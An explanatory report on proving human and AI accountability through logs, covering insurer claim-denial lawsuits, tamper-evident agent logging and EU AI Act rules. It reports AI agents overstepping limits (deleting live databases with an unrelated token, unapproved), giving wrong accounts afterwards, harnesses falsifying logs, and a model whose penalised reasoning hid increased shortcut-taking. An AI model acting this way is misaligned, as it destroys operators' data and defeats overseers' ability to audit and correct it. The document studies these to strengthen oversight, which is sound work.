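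Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It says the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, runs only after treatment, and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. A patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the lawsuit described below, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

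This is a reasonable defence of speed, because checking whether a code is on a list takes seconds and reading the patient's history would not improve that check. But in its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, and van Terheyden's case shows that the history can be relevant to that decision. The 94 per cent approval rate does not help Cigna's defence, because the dispute is about the other 6 per cent.

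Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor's sign-off leaves the same gap in the evidence of review for a fixed list's output as for a language model's.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. They said its policies promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, using the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). He held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, at an alleged 1.2 seconds per request, a doctor could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide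 whether the reviews were real.

Three of the six patients lost much of their case because of Cigna's own records. One of Cigna's medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence, and Drozd dismissed their claims about PxDx. A missing letter proves that Cigna did not use PxDx only if Cigna never failed to send or file one. The patients had to answer this evidence before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

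A letter also hurt the case of Randall Rentsch, another of the patients. According to the patients' complaint, he received a denial in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. Drozd dismissed two of Rentsch's claims as too late, partly on the ground that the letter should have alerted him. In May 2025 Cigna denied sending him a letter on that date about that treatment.

Two kinds of claim survived, one for breach of duty under the federal law on employer benefit plans and one under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and its witnesses were testifying under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the patients ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

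### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide federal health coverage for older and disabled Americans. The dispute is about post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay).

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny this care, and that it knew the model "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The complaint bases that figure on denials reversed on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate across all denials.

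UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of nH Predict's role in coverage decisions. The tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

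The same document says that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor. Suppose that nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days, the coordinator schedules a review for day 16, and a doctor ends coverage on day 17. A log that begins when the doctor opens the case would correctly show that a doctor made the decision, but it would omit the prediction that influenced the timing of the review.

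The log should therefore also contain the predicted discharge date, the review date, and whether the coordinator departed from the tool's suggestion. Denials clustered around the predicted dates would support the plaintiffs, although accurate predictions would produce the same pattern. Comparing similar patients whose coordinators chose different review dates would help separate the two explanations.

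### Which records UnitedHealth must hand over

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he kept those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining claims depend on whether they did. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that a particular patient needed another week of care.

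UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the detailed discovery requests in *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
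|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on its development, goals and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Policies and training | Material on skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Material on types of facility where it does not use the tool |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute claims from buying naviHealth | General revenue and profit figures |
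| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of those who make post-acute care recommendations | Discipline records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | Papers of its AI Review Board on nH Predict, the members' names, and government investigations | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual decisions | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | The same details for every patient in the proposed class |

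A log might show that coordinators nearly always followed the tool, and a performance target in the staff records might explain why. Elkins also rejected UnitedHealth's proposal to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict, because the plaintiffs need to compare its practices before and after. She cited a US Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' theory, but naviHealth's staff took over the reviews at the same time and may simply have been stricter.

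Withholding the source code seems reasonable while the question is who made the decision, but it would be a serious gap if the plaintiffs had to prove that the predictions were wrong.

UnitedHealth got an extension until 29 April 2026 to produce the documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

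### What a log can show about human review

An insurer that wanted to prove its doctors' reviews were real could log much more than a signature. But each kind of record can mislead, either in the insurer's favour or against it.

| Record | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the screen | The information was available to the reviewer | The important line may have been further down the page than the reviewer scrolled |
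| Documents opened | The reviewer called up the patient's file | Someone can open every attachment and read none, or read a paper copy that leaves no trace |
| Time before the decision | The most time the reviewer could have spent in that session | A window left open over lunch looks like careful work, and an easy case may properly take five seconds |
| Overrides | The reviewer sometimes disagreed with the tool | A reviewer may have nothing to override if the tool is right, or may override a few cases to meet a target |
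| Reasons given | The reviewer considered this patient | A text template can supply the same paragraph for thousands of patients |

Investigators can reduce these problems by comparing records. If one doctor takes six seconds over cases that take colleagues four minutes, the cases were probably not easy. A detail that no template could have supplied is good evidence that somebody read the file. Identical reasons do not prove that nobody read it, since the same rule may apply to many patients.

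Override rates mean little without an independent estimate of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and reviewers override 10 of them. If the tool was wrong five times, the reviewers may have been too suspicious. If a second doctor rechecks a random sample of the recommendations and finds errors in 5 per cent, the tool made about 500 mistakes and the reviewers caught 10 at most. The second review costs the operator money, but recording the first in more detail cannot replace it.

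Staff may also reasonably object to more detailed logging, in which their employer tracks every scroll and click. If managers set a minimum review time, some people will open a case and wait for the time to pass.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Even an attentive reviewer may agree too readily with the software. In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. With each image they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The researchers had made 12 of the 50 suggestions wrong.

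| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 45% |

The study was small and artificial, and an insurer's doctor works with codes and notes instead of images, so these percentages do not transfer to claims review. But all the participants were qualified and had the images in front of them. A log of which screens and documents they opened, and for how long, could have made their reviews look satisfactory.

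An operator could test for this by asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the tool's output. Doing so for every case would lose much of the time the tool saves, but a random sample would show how often the output changes reviewers' decisions and whether it improves them.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California already had a rule that only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues could deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The patients in *Kisting-Leung* rely on that rule, and Judge Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that federal benefits law displaced it.

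SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies the principle to AI, algorithms and other software tools. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), the law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. These tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

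Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a denial made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

SB 1120 also has transparency, disclosure and audit requirements, as Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes. Insurers must open the tools to inspection and describe their use in written policies. The requirements do not expressly make an insurer record what the clinician looked at, for how long, or whether the clinician saw the software's recommendation first. An insurer could publish a good policy, name a licensed doctor on every denial, and still be unable to prove that the doctor had considered a particular patient's history. The patient would have the same difficulty proving that the doctor had not. The European Union's AI Act goes a little further for some biometric systems,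 whose logs must identify the people who verified a match.

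## Logs that AI agents keep, and how to make tampering show

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody approved the deletion, which took nine seconds.

### The agent's explanation of the PocketOS deletion

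In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token, a code that works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the live data.

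One of the main pieces of evidence is the command, which Crane and Railway both published. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token was valid, so Railway's system treated the request like one from a person or an automated script. A log that recorded only the token could not have shown whether a person, a script or an AI agent had sent the request.

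The second is the agent's written answer when Crane asked why it had done this. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane called this a confession.

Parts of the agent's confession can be checked. Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published instructions and the project's own, but nothing either company published confirms the guess. A language model writes such an answer after the event, based on the conversation so far, and an angry question makes an apology more likely. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the tone to the same obsequiousness that consumer chatbots show.

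An agent can also be wrong about facts. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. It first told him that rolling back the deletion would not work (Fortune, 2025), but a Replit spokesperson said that saved checkpoints did reverse it (IT Brew, *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026).

People's accounts of the PocketOS case needed correcting too. Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane also says that every Railway token could do everything, but Abdelwahab says that tokens with narrower permissions existed and that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A record of the options Railway displayed when PocketOS created the token would help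 divide the blame.

### How a hash chain works

The deletion command is strong evidence partly because two companies had it. Many of an agent's steps leave a trace only in its own log, which the operator could edit before handing it over. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta introduced linked hashes for time-stamping documents, according to the short history in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026).

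Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case replaces its officer with an AI agent, which writes three log entries. After the claimant complains, an administrator changes the second one from "new tenant since 2 May" to "no change of tenant". The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07:10, agent opens the claim | a41c | a41c |
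| 2 | 14:07:12, tenancy check: "new tenant since 2 May", changed to "no change of tenant" | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 3 | 14:07:15, agent stops the payment | c632 | 58fa |

An investigator recomputes the hash chain from the start. Entry 1 gives a41c, which matches the log. Entry 2 gives 19d5, but the log has 7be0, so someone has changed the entry. If the administrator had also replaced 7be0 with 19d5, the investigator would have found the mismatch at entry 3, where the recomputed hash would be 58fa but the log would still have c632.

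But the administrator can replace that hash too. An ordinary computer can recompute a chain of a million entries within seconds, and the forged log will then pass every check. The only remaining sign of tampering is that the last hash is 58fa instead of c632, which can be noticed only if someone other than the administrator has kept c632.

The end of the log is also a weak point. If the administrator deletes entry 3 along with its hash, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) found a similar weakness in *Agent Flight Recorder* when they edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because, in their design, each event carries the hash of the one before, and no later event held the final event's hash.

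### Changing keys and depositing the hash

A digital signature is a code that someone computes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the agency's server signs its log, the administrator has to sign the forged version as well, which is easy when the key is on the same server.

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a method for detecting changes to a log. The logging machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted party elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a code for the first entry, puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds only key 501 and cannot work backwards to the earlier keys, so they cannot change the first 500 entries and give them valid codes. The trusted party can check those entries because it can compute every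 key from the first. The intruder can still write false entries with valid codes from entry 501 onwards.

This is a good defence against an outsider, but an operator that wants to rewrite its own log could have kept a copy of the first key. To guard against that, the operator has to deposit the latest hash with someone it does not control. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the main options:

| Deposit | What happens to the hash | Whom or what a verifier has to trust |
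|---|---|---|
| Signed message | The operator signs it and sends it out | The signing key |
| Time-stamp authority | The authority signs it together with the time | The authority |
| Public log | The log's operator adds it to a list that outsiders can check | The log's operator |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores it | The network staying available |

Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a blockchain because two organisations in a dispute may never have agreed on a neutral authority. That advantage is probably smaller in court, where a judge can hear evidence about a time-stamp authority even if the parties never agreed on it. The researchers accept that a time-stamp authority or public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough.

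The frequency of deposits matters more than the choice between them, because the operator can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. The Agent Flight Recorder makes a deposit after every 100 events, so at one event per second the operator can rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and at $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

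An operator could also keep two logs, deposit hashes from both, and later produce whichever suited it. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the operator must announce in advance which account it will use for deposits. The first deposit for each period counts, and a conflicting one is evidence of misconduct. NovaFabric uses a public log in which independent witnesses sign each new state, so whoever runs the log cannot show different versions to different auditors.

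### Proving one entry among a million

Recomputing a chain requires every entry in it, including those about other people. A Merkle tree lets someone check a single entry without reading the others.

For a log of eight entries, the program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. This gives four hashes, and repeating the step gives two and then one, the root. The operator deposits the root. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the operator hands over entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the combined hash for entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash for entries 5 to 8. The court's expert hashes entry 3, hashes the result together with each of the three supplied hashes in turn, and checks that the last result matches the deposited root.

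Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is in the log. A million is about 2^20, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, which makes the proof about 640 bytes. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published an efficient tree for logs that also gives a short proof that a later version of the log contains the earlier one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, uses similar trees across the internet.

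A tree could have helped in the ByLock cases, where the Turkish police said the raw data contained information about many other suspects. If the authorities had deposited a root when they first copied the server, they could have given Yalçınkaya the entries for user 408783, each with its proof, without revealing anyone else's. He could have checked that those entries came from the deposited data, but not that he had received all of them.

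### Why a valid log can be incomplete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of sealing solves this problem. The proof considers a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. It compares two possible histories:

1. The agent sends emails A and B, both with approval, and logs both.
2. The agent sends A and B with approval and also sends C without approval. It logs only A and B.

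The two logs have identical entries, hashes, signatures and deposits, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Since the claim is true only in the first history, the only sound verdict is that the log is not enough to settle the claim. Stronger cryptography would not help because it protects the entries, which are the same in both logs.

The limit applies only to proving such a claim true. One unapproved email is enough to prove it false. In an invented example from the same work, a mail gateway, the server that every external email must pass through, logs each delivery, and a separate authorisation server logs each approval.

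| Email | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent's log, the approval and the delivery record agree on the recipient and the attachment | Complies with the firm's policy |
| Second | The gateway delivered it, and the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the complete approval log has no entry for it | Breaks the policy, so the firm's claim is false |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost that hour of the approval log when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
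| Fourth | The gateway delivered it, but it is missing from the agent's log, which passes every check | Undecidable, because the sending account is shared |

No surviving record shows an approval for the second or third email. The two cases differ because a missing entry proves that no approval was given only if the log is complete. A company that loses part of its approval log has failed at record-keeping, but the loss doesn't prove that the agent sent anything without approval.

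A court could disagree about the second email. The firm's policy required an approval on the authorisation server, but the confirmation in the chat window is still some evidence that a person agreed. Zhao accepts that a verdict on the policy does not settle what the person understood or who is legally responsible.

In a civil case, a judge can find that an orderly log is more likely than not to be complete. How safe that inference is depends on how often agents' logs have gaps and whether a reader would notice them.

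### Twenty-eight false records with valid hashes

The software that runs an AI agent, known as a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software could add to but not rewrite, and the other 13 lacked even that.

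In their most direct test, researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and then made aider log falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the software had computed the hashes from the falsified log.

The researchers also kept a second log outside aider. One program, placed between the harness and the model, copied every request and reply, and another recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this log, which had its own hash chain and time stamps from a public service. A program that compared the two logs exposed all 28 by treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in aider's log as an invention or a change.

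The hash chain was bound to fail, since it protects whatever the software writes. The test was easy for the outside log because the researchers knew what to look for. They then ran harder tests with several harnesses, altering one passage in each record.

| Test | Altered records found | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 115 records in five formats | 109 | 37 of 115 under the exceptions set beforehand, 1 after the researchers added more |
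| 66 records, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write for itself. The 37 false alarms show that each log format needs careful work before anyone can rely on such a comparison.

The comparison also found gaps in logs that the researchers had not altered. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected them, asked for one, and logged neither the model's message nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The omissions were unintentional, and the finished logs looked complete. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

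Groups of three people read the records carefully and judged each by majority. They identified 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the genuine ones. The best AI model caught about half of the alterations with few false alarms. So a judge should not treat an orderly log as good evidence that nothing is missing.

The experiments used only programming tasks that took seven minutes at most, while commercial agents can work for hours across many systems.

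### A gateway that every action must pass

Zhao's remedy is to send important actions through a component that the agent does not control and that keeps its own record. For the firm's emails, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway to send an email.
2. The gateway checks the authorisation server for a person's approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.
3. If the approval exists, the gateway sends the email and logs the time, the recipient, the hash and the program that asked.
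4. The firm regularly compares the gateway's log with the agent's, in both directions.

People can approve a list of documents for one recipient all at once instead of approving each message separately, which reduces the risk that they will click through requests without reading them.

A gateway cannot log connections that bypass it. PocketOS's agent found a token in a file and contacted Railway directly, so a gateway would have recorded nothing unless the network also blocked direct connections. Dai and colleagues confined their 84 final runs to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of them.

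If the operator also runs the gateway, it controls both logs and can alter both. The model provider's stored copies offer a possible check. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 calls from one set of runs, and each was identical to the entry in the outside log. Railway could provide a similar check for PocketOS, but outsiders may also have something at stake. Crane blamed Railway as well as Cursor, and PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

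A gateway can also make an accurate copy of false messages. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness change the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received it, so the copied messages contained the false result. The separate record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. The operator therefore needs to record what the agent's tools did as well as the messages about it.

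A second log is a second store of people's data, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim and limiting who can see them and how long they are kept. In the benefits case, the gateway could record the claim number, action, time, approval and hash of the decision letter, and leave out the claimant's medical and financial details.

### What to log for each action, and what it costs

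A gateway's log helps only if it contains the right details. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask whether an auditor can establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If a log records a database query without its search terms, the auditor cannot establish what happened. If it shows an approved email but not that a rule had blocked an earlier version, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was getting round the rule. One missing required field can make it impossible to tell whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

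The Agent Flight Recorder uses eight groups of fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules the system checked, their versions and the results
- any human approval, including what the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and tool results the agent relied on, and whether it was in a test or live environment
- the versions of the agent and its tools
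- who delegated the task, if another agent did

Recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran is useful because software between the model and the tool can change the action before it runs. The environment field would have mattered at PocketOS only if something other than the agent had filled it in because, according to the agent's explanation, it had misjudged which environment the deletion would affect.

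These three designs all protect their records with hashes and signatures, but they measure different things:

| Design | How it works | Reported results | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditable Agents | Checks an action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record | Adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds | Cannot judge compliance if a required field is missing |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain deposits | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log | Misses any action that bypasses the recorder |
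| NovaFabric | Seals each whole run with a signature, time stamp and public log | Captured about 65 per cent of the evidence expected in ten test scenarios | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record |

Protecting logs against tampering takes far less time than a model call or database search, so speed is a poor reason for leaving them unprotected. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes. The Agent Flight Recorder's figures come mainly from simulated work, with a check on 38 real events. Its structured fields also made searching easier. In a planted incident, a text search for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the questions, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

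NovaFabric's figure was 65 per cent because it recorded every model call and tool call expected in the tests but missed other kinds of event that it does not yet capture. By design, it may also drop events when the collecting system is unavailable or the local storage is full, so that the agent can carry on. This is sensible for a research job that someone can repeat, but an agent that is about to stop someone's housing payment should wait until the gateway has recorded the action.

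Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap with special hardware that could certify that the gateway is running a known, unmodified program, so outsiders would not have to take the operator's word for it. They have not built this, and they accept that the hardware's keys could leak or that an action could bypass the gateway.

### Written reasoning as evidence of why an agent acted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator may be able to log it. This reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS confession because the model writes it before anything has gone wrong, but it can still leave out what influenced the action.

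*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one example, a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

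| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the answers associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reasoning made it look as if it was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

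At the start of that run, the reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten shortcuts, so an agent's reasoning can be a useful lead. An admission is better evidence than the lack of one. If the reasoning reads "the tenancy check failed, but I will stop the payment anyway", an investigator can compare that specific claim with the log of the check. If it doesn't mention the failed check, the agent may still have ignored it. The investigator should also ask the model's developer whether training ever penalised the reasoning, because the operator's log cannot show that.

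Some models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, which tests this ability, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. A model with this ability has not necessarily hidden anything, but if its reasoning doesn't mention something, that is weaker evidence that the model didn't consider it.

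AI models that read logs can also misjudge the evidence in them. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues asked each model to investigate agents' logs and say which of its evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Every model overstated that share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. When asked only what had happened, one model repeated the sentence that the researchers had inserted into aider's logs, presenting it as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Investigators will probably use AI to read long logs, so the log should label each passage by who or what wrote it and keep the model's reasoning separate from its tools' results.

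Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. These are fair reasons for restricting access, but discarding the reasoning loses any admissions it contains. An operator that is allowed to keep it could encrypt it and store it separately, with its hash in the main log.

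Running the agent again may be a better test of why it acted. Investigators could recreate the PocketOS job with dummy data and run it 100 times with the original information, then 100 times with the volume clearly labelled "live customer data". If the agent deleted the volume in 40 runs of the first set and 2 of the second, its explanation that it had misjudged the environment would be more believable. If the label made no difference, the explanation would look wrong.

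Such a test shows what the agent tends to do, but not what caused a particular deletion. It also requires a full record of the agent's input, which few logs contain. NovaFabric can replay a run using the model's stored replies, but only two of ten test jobs that used tools finished. The others failed because the replay sends tool requests to the live environment instead of using recorded replies. Testing a changed label requires new replies from the same version of the model, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time a case reaches court.

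## European Union law: a duty to log, and a price for not disclosing

Tesla, Cigna and Fujitsu largely decided for themselves what their systems recorded. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, will require logging in AI systems it classes as high-risk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

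The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including facial recognition, hiring, policing and decisions on public benefits. The second is mainly AI in products, such as many medical devices, that need an outside safety check under the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually the operator.

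If the benefits agency in the invented case were in an EU country, its fraud-detection system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The entry on health insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing, so it does not obviously include a private insurer's tool for refusing claims. Cars have their own approval rules, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly.

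### What a high-risk system must record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the log must help to detect emerging risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider and the operator to monitor the system in use. These purposes concern product supervision. An entry that would help an injured person may also serve one of them, but Article 12 does not mention claims or courts.

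The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. These systems must at least be able to log:

- the start and end of each use
- the database searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The minimum list of what logs must record, which includes the period of use and the input data, applies only to remote biometric identification, although *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) describes these two items as requirements for all high-risk systems.

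Suppose police compare a still from a shop's camera with a database of photographs and arrest the man whose picture comes up. His lawyer could learn from the log which still the police used and whom to call as witnesses. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two names in a log do not prove that the checks were separate, because the second officer may have seen the first one's "confirmed" before looking at the faces. The list does not require the similarity score, the other candidates or the contents of the officers' screens.

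The system also does not have to log inputs that produced no match. This protects people who walked past a camera, but it makes it harder for the defence to find out how often the system fails to identify the right person.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging rules, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Many summaries still give the old date. Afroze's paper, published on 31 August, does so because Afroze wrote it in May, before the law changed.

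| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's general start date, including the rule on serious incidents (Article 73) |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and retention duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

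Except for those intended for public authorities, systems on the market before the start date become subject to the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. According to the regulation's preamble, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs, because the provider sold the first copy in November 2027. Whether retraining the model counts as a significant design change will probably be disputed.

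The 2026 amendments could also narrow the logging duty for products. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit specific requirements, including those on logging, where a product safety law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the details by August 2027.

### Keeping the log, and leaving the system alone

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and operators to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. When software runs on the provider's servers, an agency that can only view its log through a web page may not have the log under its control, in which case the duty to keep it falls on the provider.

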